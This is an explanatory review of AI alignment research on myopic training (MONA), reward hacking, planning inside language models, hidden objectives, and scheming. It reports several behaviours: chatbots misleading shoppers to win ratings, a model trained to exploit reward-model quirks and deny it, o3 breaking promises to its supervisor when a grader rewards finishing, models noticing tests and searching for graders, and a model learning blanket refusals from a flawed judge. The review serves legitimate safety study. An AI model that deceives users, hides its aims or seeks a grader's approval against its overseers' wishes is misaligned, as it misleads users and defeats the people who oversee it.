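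He also said he would let the overseer see the immediate result of each click before scoring it, because that seemed safe and should prevent many silly errors. Strictly, this gives the agent an incentive to control one more state than the MONA theorem allows. But that incentive extends only to the next page that loads, whereas the loan agent's approval depended on everything up to the final decision.

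### Shoppers who learn the outcome

The case for showing overseers more of what happens is strong. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that judging an answer by its predicted value encourages a chatbot to mislead the person making the prediction. They study reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method in which people compare a model's answers and training favours the ones they prefer. Their argument bears on MONA, since Lindner told Filan that this method is more or less MONA already, because developers typically optimize one response at a time.

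Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution. No set in the shop has it, but the chatbot claims one does. If she is 90 per cent sure the claim is true, and a suitable set is worth 1 to her and an unsuitable one −1, she expects 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 from buying it. She rates the conversation highly and buys the television, which is actually worth −1 to her.

Liang and colleagues describe the difference with two averages. Let *s* be the true state of the world after the conversation, including what the televisions can do, and let EU(*s*) be how well things can be expected to go for the user from there. In simplified notation, a rater who looks ahead and a rater who sees a simulated outcome report

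$$V_{\text{foresight}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b}\,[EU(s)]\qquad\qquad V_{\text{hindsight}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P}\,[EU(s)]$$

Here *b* is what the rater believes after talking to the chatbot, and *P* is what the simulator assumes. The chatbot can change *b* by what it says, but it can't change *P* as long as the experimenters keep the conversation out of the simulator's input. Even an inaccurate simulator removes the reward for lying about the product, because its errors don't depend on what the chatbot said.

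To test this, they trained small open models (Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B) as advisers on shopping, restaurants and online courses. In the shopping task, a simulated customer chose among three products, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot could see the facts, but the customer couldn't. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played both the customer and the simulator. Depending on the condition, it rated the chatbot either straight after the conversation or after seeing how the purchase had turned out. Each task had 10,000 comparisons for training.

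They measured *true utility*, which is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the product fails her requirement. If the product meets it, utility is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price she paid. Llama-2-7B trained on immediate ratings ended with a true utility of −0.71, although its average rating was 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1. When trained with simulated outcomes, it ended with a utility of 0.18 and an average rating of 0.41. When the small chatbot's own model simulated the outcomes, less accurately, utility was still 0.12.

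They also had 200 people use pre-written answers from two versions of Llama-3-8B to shop for products with hidden features. Participants rated the chatbot once after deciding and again after buyers found out whether the product met their needs. Buyers could then return it, and these returns gave the regret rate.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
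| Rating after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

People liked the two chatbots about equally until they learned what they had bought. The raters in the immediate condition tried to look ahead, but training on their forecasts taught the chatbot to inflate them. An agent that cared about the customer's eventual satisfaction would have told the truth and sometimes received a lower rating. Training on predicted value selected against such an agent, as it would have selected against the berry lover. The resulting chatbot catered to the rater's opinion at the expense of her interests.

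Some of what the chatbots learned carried over to tasks other than shopping. Before this training, Llama-3-8B had an average accuracy of 0.44 on a set of tests for made-up answers. After training on shopping alone, the version trained with simulated outcomes scored 0.50, and the version trained on immediate ratings scored 0.43. The gain from simulated outcomes is modest, but it shows that a policy can learn something broader than the particular answers that earned reward.

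Farquhar and colleagues reply that misleading a customer in this way is a single-step hack, which MONA doesn't claim to prevent. They worry about plans that need several steps, and give the frozen loan officer as an example of how feedback based on outcomes can go wrong. For future systems more capable than people, they think it would be safer to keep judging by foresight and deal with single-step hacks by other means, such as better tools for checking an agent's work.

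The results of both experiments can be right because the final score matched the designers' aims in only one of them. In the shopping task, it measured whether the customer got what she needed at a good price, so an agent that pursued it over any number of steps would have served her well. In the loan task, it rewarded decisions based on nationality, which the designers wanted to prevent, so making approval depend more on the outcome also made approval reward those decisions more.

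Simulated outcomes also give only partial protection. The chatbot can't alter the simulator's facts about a television, but it still influences which television the customer buys. If the shop had used its own profit as the final score, the chatbot could have scored well by steering her towards expensive sets, much as the loan agent influenced the frozen copy.

Liang and colleagues' raters misjudged the answers because they couldn't see the table of features. An overseer with that table could have marked down the false claim about the television at once, without waiting for an outcome or simulating one. That fits MONA's advice to reward only steps that the overseer can evaluate accurately. That advice would be much harder to follow where nobody has such a table, as with advice on a career or a medical treatment. Liang and colleagues also acknowledge that a single simulated consequence may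 not be enough for decisions that unfold over many stages, and they leave that problem to future work.

### Two steps, and then what

Multi-step reward hacking is expected to become dangerous over long plans, but both of MONA's language-model tasks last two steps. Farquhar and colleagues also tried a longer third task, in which two agents with private spending limits bid against each other in a series of auctions. They expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at low prices, and MONA to teach them to bid honestly up to their limits. Agents given ordinary training tried cooperating but always returned to honest bidding, so there was no hack for MONA to prevent. The researchers suspect that long episodes and two agents learning at once made the training too hard.

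Lindner told Filan in June 2025 that realistic demonstrations were the main thing his team had hoped for and hadn't achieved. They had done the work more than a year earlier, when it was much harder to train language models over many turns. He agreed that nobody would build a real coding agent the way they had, and he thought of the tasks as controlled examples of particular kinds of misbehaviour.

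No larger or longer test of MONA on language models seems to have been published in 2025 or 2026, though one may exist. Heath's follow-up, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, used the gridworld again. Farquhar and colleagues gave developers little reason to hurry. They advised against using MONA on current systems because they thought monitoring and fixing reward hacks would usually be enough.

Lindner had doubts about a project designed only to compare kinds of approval. He preferred to start with a task where developers want the best agent they can get and work out how to apply MONA to it, which would require trying different kinds of approval. He also wanted to study models that reason at length before answering, because developers often reward only the final answer. Each stretch of reasoning could count as a step, with an overseer judging whether it was a sensible way to continue.

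## Next-word predictors that plan ahead

The loan agents wrote useful summaries although nobody rewarded them for it, presumably because Gemini had already learned from human text how people summarize things. In their blog post, Farquhar and colleagues compare agents trained on approval one step at a time to language models, which learn to predict text one token at a time yet can write a coherent paragraph. They attribute this ability to imitating "short-horizon patterns created by planning beings". An agent might pick up planning from a far-sighted overseer in much the same way.

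The comparison works only if these models look ahead and learned to do so from one-step training. There is now good evidence that some of them look ahead, at least a little. But the usual way of training a language model is not strictly one-step.

### A rabbit at the line break

A model can finish a rhyming couplet by improvising, writing one word after another and looking for a rhyme only at the end, or by choosing a rhyme early and writing towards it. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) counts the second approach as planning only if the network represents the later word in advance and that representation influences the words in between.

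Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for such a representation in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by their employer, Anthropic. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To see how the model produced this line, they built a more readable stand-in for the network from 30 million *features*, units that each tend to respond to one recognizable concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, although the researchers had expected it to improvise.

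When the experimenters suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model switched to lines such as "His hunger was a powerful habit", dropping the comparison that had led up to the rabbit. They also injected the feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 random poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70 per cent of cases. For example, after "The silver moon casts its gentle light", injecting "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green". The couplet no longer rhymed, but the line still made sense and led naturally to its last word.

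Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half the poems they studied, perhaps because the model does not always plan or because their features did not cover every word. They also say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose to present the successes. So the study shows that this kind of planning happens, but not how common it is.

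### How far ahead, and in which models

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, later looked for the same thing in five Qwen-3 models, which anyone can download. The models had 0.6 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). In one test, a model had to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". A model that writes "an" here needs some idea that "accountant" is coming. The two smallest models always wrote "a", while the largest chose "an" more than 80 per cent of the time when it was correct. Setting the features for the coming word to zero made the models worse at choosing "an". When a model had failed, making those features five times stronger often corrected it.

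Couplets were harder, and the largest model rhymed about 60 per cent of the time. When the experimenters turned up the features for a different rhyme at the end of the first line, the larger models switched to it about 40 per cent of the time. However, the words in between did little to make the new rhyme easier to reach, since a model steered towards that rhyme was just as likely to reach it from its original half-finished line as from the rewritten one.

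Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, were more positive. They tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, steering each one towards a different rhyme at a single token near the end of the first line. A Gemma 2 model that had written "Soaring above where true joy will sing" as its second line now wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". They then deleted the first line and the last word of the second, and asked the model to fill in the missing word. Every model produced the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the rest of the second line must have been leading towards it.

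These results may not conflict, because the models could be planning only a few words ahead. Hanna and Ameisen found that features for a word such as "night" became active shortly before a phrase like "in the night". In one Gemma 2 model, Maar and colleagues traced the rhyme to two components that mattered mostly towards the end of the line.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, showed how easily an observer can overestimate planning. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the coming rhyme from a network's internal state at the line break, and the probes worked better in larger models. They then replaced that state with one from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the swap changed the rhyme in up to 63 per cent of samples, though they used only five pairs of prompts. In Qwen3 models up to 32 billion parameters and Llama models up to 70 billion, the swap had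 almost no effect. Those models still drew on the last word of the first line and did not use the information at the line break.

How far ahead a model plans also depends on the task. In *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), models trained on an artificial grammar prepared mainly for the next few tokens, while models trained to find paths carried information about much later tokens.

### Later errors and earlier computation

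A transformer, the type of network behind all these models, computes an internal state at each token. It uses the state to predict the next token, but later positions also look back at it. Training adds up the errors of all the predictions and adjusts the network to reduce the total. If *h_i* is the state at token *i* and *L_j* is the error of the prediction made at token *j*, the signal that adjusts *h_i* is

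$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_i}=\frac{\partial L_i}{\partial h_i}+\sum_{j>i}\frac{\partial L_j}{\partial h_i}$$

The first term comes from the state's next prediction, and the sum comes from all later predictions. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026) splits the signal this way and concludes that training mixes two jobs in the same state, predicting the next word and preparing for later predictions.

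Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an action for what follows it, but next-word training does not reward predictions this way, because its text is fixed. If the model predicts "hare" and the next word in the text is "rabbit", training continues from "rabbit", a practice known as teacher forcing. The model therefore gains nothing by predicting a word that would make the rest easier. In that sense the training is one-step for outputs, though later errors still influence what the model computes and stores along the way.

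MONA as usually implemented on a transformer would leave this path open. If the policy rereads its first step while producing its second, the second step's reward also adjusts the computation on the first step's text. One-step rewards alone therefore don't make the network's internal computation short-sighted. This doesn't contradict the theorem about control incentives, because the first action still isn't rewarded for its consequences.

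### What models lose without it

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, tested how much the influence of later errors matters by removing it. They distinguished two explanations for why earlier states help with later predictions. In *pre-caching*, the network computes something it doesn't need yet because it will be useful later. In *breadcrumbs*, whatever helps with the present word also happens to help with later ones. Their "myopic" training deletes the sum in the formula, so it doesn't reward pre-caching, and any help for later words has to come from breadcrumbs.

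They first designed a task that rewards preparation. The network reads a series of random numbers and at some positions has to take the previous ten numbers, multiply each by 10, and add up the sines of the results. This is easy if it computes each sine as the number arrives, even though that sine doesn't help with the answer at that position. When the network had to give the sum at every position, ordinary training reached an error of 0.0074, while myopic training reached 1.26, no better than always answering zero. Ordinary training taught the network to prepare even when it had to give the sum at only one position in a hundred and about nine in ten sines went unused.

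The difference was much smaller on real text. They trained GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, from scratch on passages of 64 tokens. The last column below converts the average error into the typical probability the model assigned to the correct next token.

| GPT-2 training | Average error | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 | 3.8% |
| Myopic | 3.40 | 3.3% |
| Unable to read earlier tokens | 5.33 | 0.5% |

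The myopic model still used earlier words well, so most of their benefit came from breadcrumbs. It did better than the ordinary model at the start of a passage, where it could use all its capacity to predict the next word, and then fell behind. In another run, a model read the ordinary model's stored states but was trained only to make its own next prediction. Its error was 3.26, so preparing for later words barely worsened ordinary GPT-2's next-word predictions.

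To test larger models, Wu and colleagues further trained the Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. From the 70-million-parameter model upwards, removing later errors from the training signal worsened prediction more as model size grew, though they show this only in plots. All these models had already had ordinary training and may have kept some of the preparation for later words that they learned then, so the plots may understate the effect.

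Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, found that myopic training raised the error of tiny models trained on children's stories much more than Wu and colleagues had found. The error was 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training, so the typical probability given to the correct token fell from about 8 per cent to under 4. The two studies used different data and models. Wu and colleagues also let later errors train the weights that make an earlier state readable to later positions, while Rofin and colleagues blocked this, which probably explains part of the difference. Rofin and colleagues' myopic models learned simple grammar about as well as the ordinary ones.

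They also identified a route that neither explanation covers, which they call *circuit sharing*. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a computation it learns because it helps the immediate prediction at one position will also run at positions where it doesn't. In Gemma 2 2B, a larger model that they examined without retraining, the features most useful for predicting several tokens ahead tended not to be the ones that mainly served later predictions. They take this as strong evidence for breadcrumbs.

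### Learning foresight from far-sighted sources

One-step training can teach a model to look ahead without any help from errors on later words. Someone who writes "an" before "accountant" already knows which noun is coming. A model that guesses the noun predicts the article better, so training on the article's error alone rewards the guess. Similarly, a poet who has "rabbit" in mind chooses earlier words to suit it, and a model that works out the likely rhyme predicts those words better. As with Christiano's Arthur, a model may need to do some planning to predict a planner well.

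An overseer's approval could work the same way, as Ngo argued in the berries case. The policy uses the same weights at every step, so it can apply what it learned at one step to others. But the overseer gives it only one number for each action, while a poem shows the results of the poet's planning word by word. Approval is therefore likely to be less effective than text for teaching planning from scratch, and better suited to encouraging planning that a language model has already learned.

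The evidence does not prove that strictly one-step training produces the planning seen in Claude. Neither Wu and colleagues nor Rofin and colleagues looked for planned rhymes in their myopic models. Claude's training also went beyond next-word prediction, and Maar and colleagues found more planning in models after instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

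Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning may put more pressure on a model to plan, because the model has to continue from its own words. If it writes "a" where it needed "an", the training text no longer corrects the mistake. MONA removes this pressure between steps but not within a step. A single step can be far longer than a couplet, and the overseer sees only the finished text.

### Planning a rhyme without wanting one

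The model reasoned ahead when it planned a line of verse to end in "rabbit", though only by one line. This isn't evidence of a long-horizon goal, because the model didn't sacrifice any predictive accuracy to reach the rhyme. The researchers had it choose the likeliest token each time, so every word leading to "rabbit" was also its best prediction at that point. A predictor with a goal of its own would sometimes choose a less likely word now to bring about a later one, which next-word training never rewards.

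The model may have had rhyming as an aim even though it dropped the rhyme without resistance when experimenters injected "green", because the injection changed the plan itself. A person who wanted the rhyme might also write towards "green" if an experimenter could replace the word she had in mind.

A researcher who found a forecast of next month's sales inside the shop agent would know that the agent could plan, but not what goal the planning served. The forecast would still be worth finding, because planning that never appears in the output could help a model pursue a secret goal without alerting anyone monitoring it. Hanna and Ameisen raise this worry, though they saw little complex planning in Qwen-3. Evidence of the agent's goal would have to come from a test like closing the shop, which does not involve its internal states.

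## A model trained to please its reward models

The rhyme experiments could show what a model was planning but not what it was aiming at, because nobody knew its aim beforehand. Another approach is to give a model a known aim and look for signs of it. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (March 2025). They trained a model to please its reward models and to hide that aim, then asked four teams to investigate it.

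A reward model is a program that predicts how highly people would rate an answer. Developers train it on human judgments and then use it to score answers in place of people, so it acts as the overseer during much of a chatbot's training. The reward model makes systematic mistakes, and a chatbot can earn high scores by exploiting them.

Anthropic researchers later rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights anyone can download. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes the three stages of its training.

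### Fifty-two quirks

In the first stage, Llama trained on synthetic documents about 52 quirks that a University of Oxford study had supposedly discovered in reward models. For example, reward models supposedly prefer recipes with chocolate, even where it makes no sense, and give lower scores to health advice that sends people to a doctor.

The second stage rewarded the model for exploiting the quirks. For each prompt, the experimenters sampled six answers, four of them under an instruction to maximize the reward model's score. A classifier counted the quirks each answer exploited. The experimenters then used direct preference optimization to train the model toward the two answers that exploited the most quirks and away from the two that exploited the fewest. They withheld five quirks from this stage by removing every example where the classifier found that one of them applied.

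The third stage taught the model to deny all this when questioned. Denying it served the model's aim of pleasing reward models, because one of the 52 quirks was that reward models give very low scores to answers that admit flaws in training.

Sheshadri and colleagues then tested five rewarded quirks and the five withheld ones, with 100 prompts for each. The second stage increased exploitation of both groups, and the third stage didn't undo this. They plot the rates but don't give the numbers.

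The rise in the withheld quirks is hard to explain as a set of separate habits, because practice at putting chocolate in recipes doesn't teach a model to do something unrelated that it has only read about. The two are connected because reward models supposedly like both. Before the third stage, when asked why it gave odds alongside a percentage, the model said that reward models favour this, though it denied having any explicit rule. Sheshadri and colleagues also found a feature inside the network that was active when the model exploited several different quirks and when it read the documents describing them. In the original Llama, however, the same feature responds to chemistry and other technical text, so it may not represent pleasing a judge.

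Other results make the aim look shallower. When the experimenters trained the model to copy the high-scoring answers, it exploited the rewarded quirks more than it had after reading the documents, but the withheld quirks less. They suspect that their filter missed some examples, which taught the model not to use the withheld quirks. Whether the model learned something general therefore depended on the details of the training.

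The other result comes from a test with new quirks, which none of the model's training had mentioned. The model read several news articles, one of which revealed a preference such as a liking for bullet points, and then answered a question about another article. If it wanted to please its judge, it should have adopted the preference more often when the article attributed it to a reward model than when it attributed it to, say, a mathematician. Llama did so only slightly more often, and the confidence intervals largely overlapped. In the original model, which Marks and colleagues built from Claude Haiku, this difference grew by 11 percentage points over training. The Llama version seems to have learned to use what it had memorized about reward models, but it shows little sign that it would look for new ways to please them.

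The experimenters also deliberately gave the model this aim, by telling it about its judges at length and sampling many of its training answers under an instruction to maximize the score. The result shows that a model can hold such an aim, but not that ordinary training on a judge's scores would produce one. The model learned to seek approval, which is different from having a long-term goal. Each scored answer was a single reply, so the model never had to accept a low score now for a higher one later.

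### When the judge is wrong

A policy that earns high approval may be aiming at the approval, or at what the overseer wants when she gives it. Or it may have absorbed her standards without having any aim concerning her, as a person may keep writing in a teacher's style without thinking about the teacher. All three policies behave the same way as long as the overseer judges correctly. The table shows what each would do if she wrongly rewarded chocolate in soup.

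| Policy | If training rewarded the error | If it has only read about the error | Once it hears that someone has corrected the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aims at the verdict | adds chocolate | adds chocolate | stops |
| Aims at what the overseer wants | leaves it out and loses reward | leaves it out | still leaves it out |
| Has absorbed the judge's standards | adds chocolate | leaves it out | keeps adding it until retrained |

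Sheshadri and colleagues' model behaves like the first policy in the middle column. They didn't test the last column, which would give better evidence. A policy that aims at the verdict should change its behaviour as soon as it believes the verdict has changed.

When the shop owner decides to retire, her wishes and her verdicts change together, so the first two policies both lead the agent to sell everything. The policies differ in the berry patch example. An agent that knows the fertilizer is poisonous spreads it anyway if it aims for a good verdict from the overseer, and refuses if it aims for what she wants.

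That refusal looks like the product of a long-horizon goal, but the same agent would stop gathering berries if she no longer wanted any. Because it takes its aims from her, it would pass the test for inherited foresight that the profit-seeking shop agent fails, even though it doesn't stop where her approval stops. So an observer who sees an agent defy its overseer also needs to know whether the agent would follow her if she changed her mind. Christiano's Arthur, which predicts what Hugh would say after long thought, would also leave the fertilizer alone if that thought would have shown Hugh his mistake.

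### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Researchers at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, and OpenAI have tried a version of the last column on models whose aims nobody had planted. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. They measure this by changing the belief and checking whether the behaviour changes with it.

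Changing only the belief about the grader isn't enough. If a model learns that the grader likes a certain coding style and adopts it, it may have concluded that users like the style too. So the experimenters make two copies of the model and train them on opposite sets of invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers style *f* and the company's leadership prefers the alternative, and in the other copy's documents the preferences are swapped. If R is the rate at which a copy uses *f*, G the grader and D the developer, the measure is

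$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f})-R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

A policy that tries to get a good verdict from the grader has a positive gap, up to 100 percentage points. A policy that does what the developer wants has a negative gap. A policy that has only learned a standard writes the same way in both copies, so its gap is close to zero.

Some models recognized prompts that simply stated the preferences as a test, so they avoided such prompts. One model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

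The most striking result comes from versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. In one task, the model has to promise its supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it can finish a piece of code only by using that tool.

| Version of o3 | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards finishing | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
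|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In each case the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. In one transcript, the late version recalled that leadership treated broken promises as a serious failure, reasoned that the grader would run the tests, and broke its promise. The late version also broke its promise about as often before it had read any documents as after reading that the grader rewards finishing. Presumably it was already acting as if finishing was what counted. But it stopped when it came to believe that finishing was not what counted, which we would not expect if it had absorbed finishing as its own standard.

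The gap between grader and developer or user also grew over the training run, on average, across 14 coding tests with harmless choices of style, such as single or double quotation marks. Gaps between other pairs, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little. The experimenters also tested open models that Redwood Research, a safety organization, had allowed to learn to cheat on coding tasks. On one choice of style, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

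Højmark and colleagues tested their method on three models, trained respectively to please the grader, users and leadership. It correctly identified whom each model followed in most cases, but on three of the four tests the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. Their evidence for growth during training comes from a single run, and most of the tasks are short. The run also rewarded outcomes, so it shows what strong training on a grader's scores can produce but is weaker evidence about one-step approval.

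### Reasoning about the grader unasked

Reading documents about a grader might prompt a model to think about graders, so it matters whether models do this without such prompting. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) searched o3's written reasoning for *metagaming*, their term for reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario the task presents. They used another model to flag relevant passages from several versions of o3 saved during the same stretch of training.

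Metagaming became more common during training, both in tests of skill and in tests of good conduct. In the conduct tests, the share of answers in which the model said it was probably in such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent, although the training included no such tasks. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, since metagaming also rose in a task where the length of the reasoning hardly changed. The model began using "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever was judging it, and sometimes searched its surroundings for a grading program.

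Safety training cut metagaming from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent and misconduct from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent in a task that tempts the model to falsify records, but it only cut metagaming from 62.1 to 58.3 per cent in an impossible coding task. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model that stopped falsifying records had better reasons or had only stopped writing the old ones down. A comment on *a toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* quotes them as saying that further capabilities training also increased reasoning about reward in models that had already had safety training, though they hadn't studied this in depth. In ordinary use, metagaming appeared in about 0.03 per cent of the ChatGPT replies they sampled.

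A model can also represent its grader without mentioning it. Højmark and colleagues review reports by Anthropic on its own models. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the network's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training.

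Not everyone thinks this amounts to an aim. The forum post *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade* distinguishes reflexes instilled by reward from the flexible pursuit of reward. Its author complains that coding assistants keep presenting unfinished work as a success even after a user has convinced them that he dislikes it. A model that wanted to please him, or even to fool a careless judge into thinking he was satisfied, ought to adjust. A critic in the discussion cited the experiments on o3 as evidence that models do adapt to what they think a grader wants. The author replied that he already accepted this but thought it depended on the context. That seems the best reading of the evidence so far, since a model can seek a favorable verdict in tasks that resemble its training and follow habits elsewhere.

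None of this reasoning requires the model to look beyond the current task. In one transcript, o3 wrote that "we only care about grade for this conversation." But Højmark and colleagues note that their measure can't distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it for some later purpose, such as avoiding retraining. The second model would have a long-horizon goal, and would stop seeking the grader's approval once the grader could no longer affect it.

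### Twelve capitals

A much simpler experiment shows a policy adopting a judge's standards, including its mistakes. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained small language models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer earned 1 if the judge accepted it and 0 if not, and "I don't know" always earned 0.5. The judge was another language model, set to accept an answer only when its confidence in that answer was very high.

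Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 12 training questions about the capitals of former states, but the judge rejected 11 of the answers. After training, the model refused to name 98 per cent of the 187 other former-state capitals it could name before, including Rome for the Roman Empire. When the experimenters blocked the words "I don't know", it correctly named 94 per cent of those it had refused to name, so it had learned to withhold answers it could still give.

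A policy that aimed at the truth would have kept answering, and lost reward on those 11 questions. But the refusals could come from a policy that aims at the judge's verdict. If the judge accepts one former-state capital in 12, answering earns about 0.08 on average and refusing earns 0.5, so a model with only this record to go on should refuse them all. Two other results fit that explanation less well. The model refused most of the former-state capitals that its own judge would have accepted. And when the experimenters set the verdicts by hand so that 8 of the 12 answers earned the reward, it still refused 85 per cent of the unseen capitals, although answering had earned 0.67 on average. The grader in that run also rejected most answers on other subjects, which may have made the model refuse more often. Still, the model behaves more like one that has learned a rule about a kind of question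 than one that estimates what a judge will say.

Isolated mistakes had much less effect. Yue and Vance built a grader that accepted wrong answers without any pattern. After training, it accepted 83 to 85 per cent of the model's wrong answers on training questions but only 35 to 36 per cent on new ones, the rate expected by chance. The model had memorized the individual errors without learning anything general from them. This supports Ngo's view that an overseer should worry most about mistakes with a common source, because a policy can generalize only those. Replacing one judge with a majority vote of five didn't help, because the judges had the same doubts about former states.

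## Short training episodes that reward long-term aims

Training that grades one conversation at a time easily explains why a model would have the short-term aim of getting a good grade for the current conversation. It is harder to explain how such training could give a model an aim that extends beyond the conversation. Carlsmith (2023) studied this question in *Scheming AIs* because he worried about *scheming*, his term for AI systems performing well in training so that they can gain power later. A schemer needs a goal that outlasts the task, because otherwise it would have no reason to seek power later.

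### The period that training covers

Carlsmith defines the *incentivized episode* as the period, starting with an action, during which the action's consequences can still affect the updates that training makes to the model. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, no update can depend on anything that happens after 1 July, so the episode lasts at most six months and usually much less.

The *intuitive episode* is whatever natural unit developers reward, such as a game of chess or a chat with a user. Developers tend to assume that it matches the true episode, but Krueger and colleagues' agents sometimes learned to cooperate with their future selves, which shows that the two can differ. Carlsmith warns that an episode's true length is hard to know without looking closely at the training process and running experiments.

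Under MONA, the incentivized episode should be a single step. If a shop owner waits a week before scoring her agent, the episode becomes a week long. If a developer keeps whichever agent made the most money over a year, the episode becomes longer still, though Carlsmith expects this kind of selection to be much weaker than the direct updates, depending on the details.

A *beyond-episode goal* concerns what happens after the training episode ends. Suppose developers reward an agent for the gold coins it collects in a ten-minute episode. It could learn to want coins within those ten minutes or over all time, and with either goal it might collect the same number during the episode. Carlsmith compares this to evolution, which has never selected people for the effects of their actions a trillion years later, although some people care about what the world will be like then.

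### Why a goal might outlast its episode

The argument against expecting such goals is that consequences after the episode can't affect the updates, so training puts no direct pressure on a model to care about them. Training also penalizes a model that gives up reward for their sake. Carlsmith imagines a model that has five minutes to solve a math problem and instead writes an impassioned letter urging the world to solve it within the next century. The letter might make a solution more likely, but it earns a bad score.

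On the other hand, goals don't usually include a time limit. A model could naturally learn the goal "solve this problem", which doesn't imply that the solution stops mattering after five minutes. Making the model indifferent after that point would take extra work, and developers may not know how to do it. Even if a model learned a time limit, it might learn it in the wrong units. An assistant that always had 100 clicks to finish a task in training has no obvious way to convert that limit into days after deployment, when a user might take a month to reply.

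A model could also develop a longer-term goal by reflecting on what it wants. Training it to collect coins might leave a mix of habits and impulses that all favour collecting coins, and the model might later conclude that it really wants as many coins as possible, forever. Some people have arrived at very long-term aims by reflecting on ethics. Carlsmith gives this comparison limited weight, because many people never reflect in this way and those who do often still choose short-term aims.

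He also considers whether gradient descent could make a model's goals longer-term because schemers score well. Gradient descent changes a network in tiny steps, and each step has to improve the reward. Carlsmith thinks a tiny adjustment to the brain of a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family couldn't make him care about the distant future. He doesn't rule out such a change in a network, because networks have so many adjustable numbers that intuitions about what small steps can do are unreliable.

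Developers can try to remove a model's long-term aims by offering it fewer coins now in exchange for many more after the episode, and training it not to accept. This works only while the model doesn't understand that it is being trained. A model that does understand, and wants coins over all time, may turn the offer down to hide that aim.

### Paying today for next year's profit

Carlsmith thinks training on longer episodes makes goals that extend beyond the episode somewhat more likely, mainly because the model gets more practice thinking about distant consequences. He is more worried about short episodes that developers use to get a model to optimize for long-term outcomes.

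His example is a company that wants a model to maximize its profit over the next year. Waiting a year before each reward would make training take far too long, but the company can reward the model today if its recent behaviour looks likely to lead to profit next year.

This is nearly the same as MONA's approval, with two differences. Carlsmith lets the company look at whatever results arrive soon enough to be useful, while MONA's overseer relies on prediction. Carlsmith's company also wants the model to care about next year's profit for its own sake, although the reward depends only on today's assessment. He calls this a deliberate form of goal misgeneralization, in which a model learns a goal other than the one that training rewards. MONA's designers would count the same result as a failure, or at least a risk, yet both sets of trainers might give identical rewards for identical behaviour.

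The company might fail and get a model that aims to impress its assessors. Carlsmith thinks the chance of success depends on how good the assessors are. He compares the model to an employee whose supervisor is hard to manipulate and judges very well what will bring in profit. The employee may get better reviews by simply working for profit than by wasting time thinking about the supervisor.

In the example of the poisonous fertilizer, an overseer's mistake led training to favour the agent that followed her opinion. But if Carlsmith's employee is a good model, training may slightly favour an agent that cares about the outcome when the overseer judges well. An excellent overseer gives the agent better guidance but may also make a long-horizon goal more likely. Whether that is dangerous depends on whether the agent acquires the goal she had in mind.

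Carlsmith thinks short episodes might not keep a model from adopting long-term aims, for two reasons. First, rewarding long-term aims gets the model used to forecasting, and it may come to value some of the things it forecasts. Second, how far ahead the model thinks depends on how far ahead its assessors look, not on the length of the episode, so a model rewarded for one-minute decisions could spend all its training thinking about the next decade.

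The assessors' predictions are also noisier than real results. They may be able to tell that the model's work will probably make the company successful in three years, but not whether it will also do a lot of harm to other people. If they could wait for the results, they could reward a model that aims for honest profit and penalize one that aims for profit at any cost, but because they judge in advance, they reward both.

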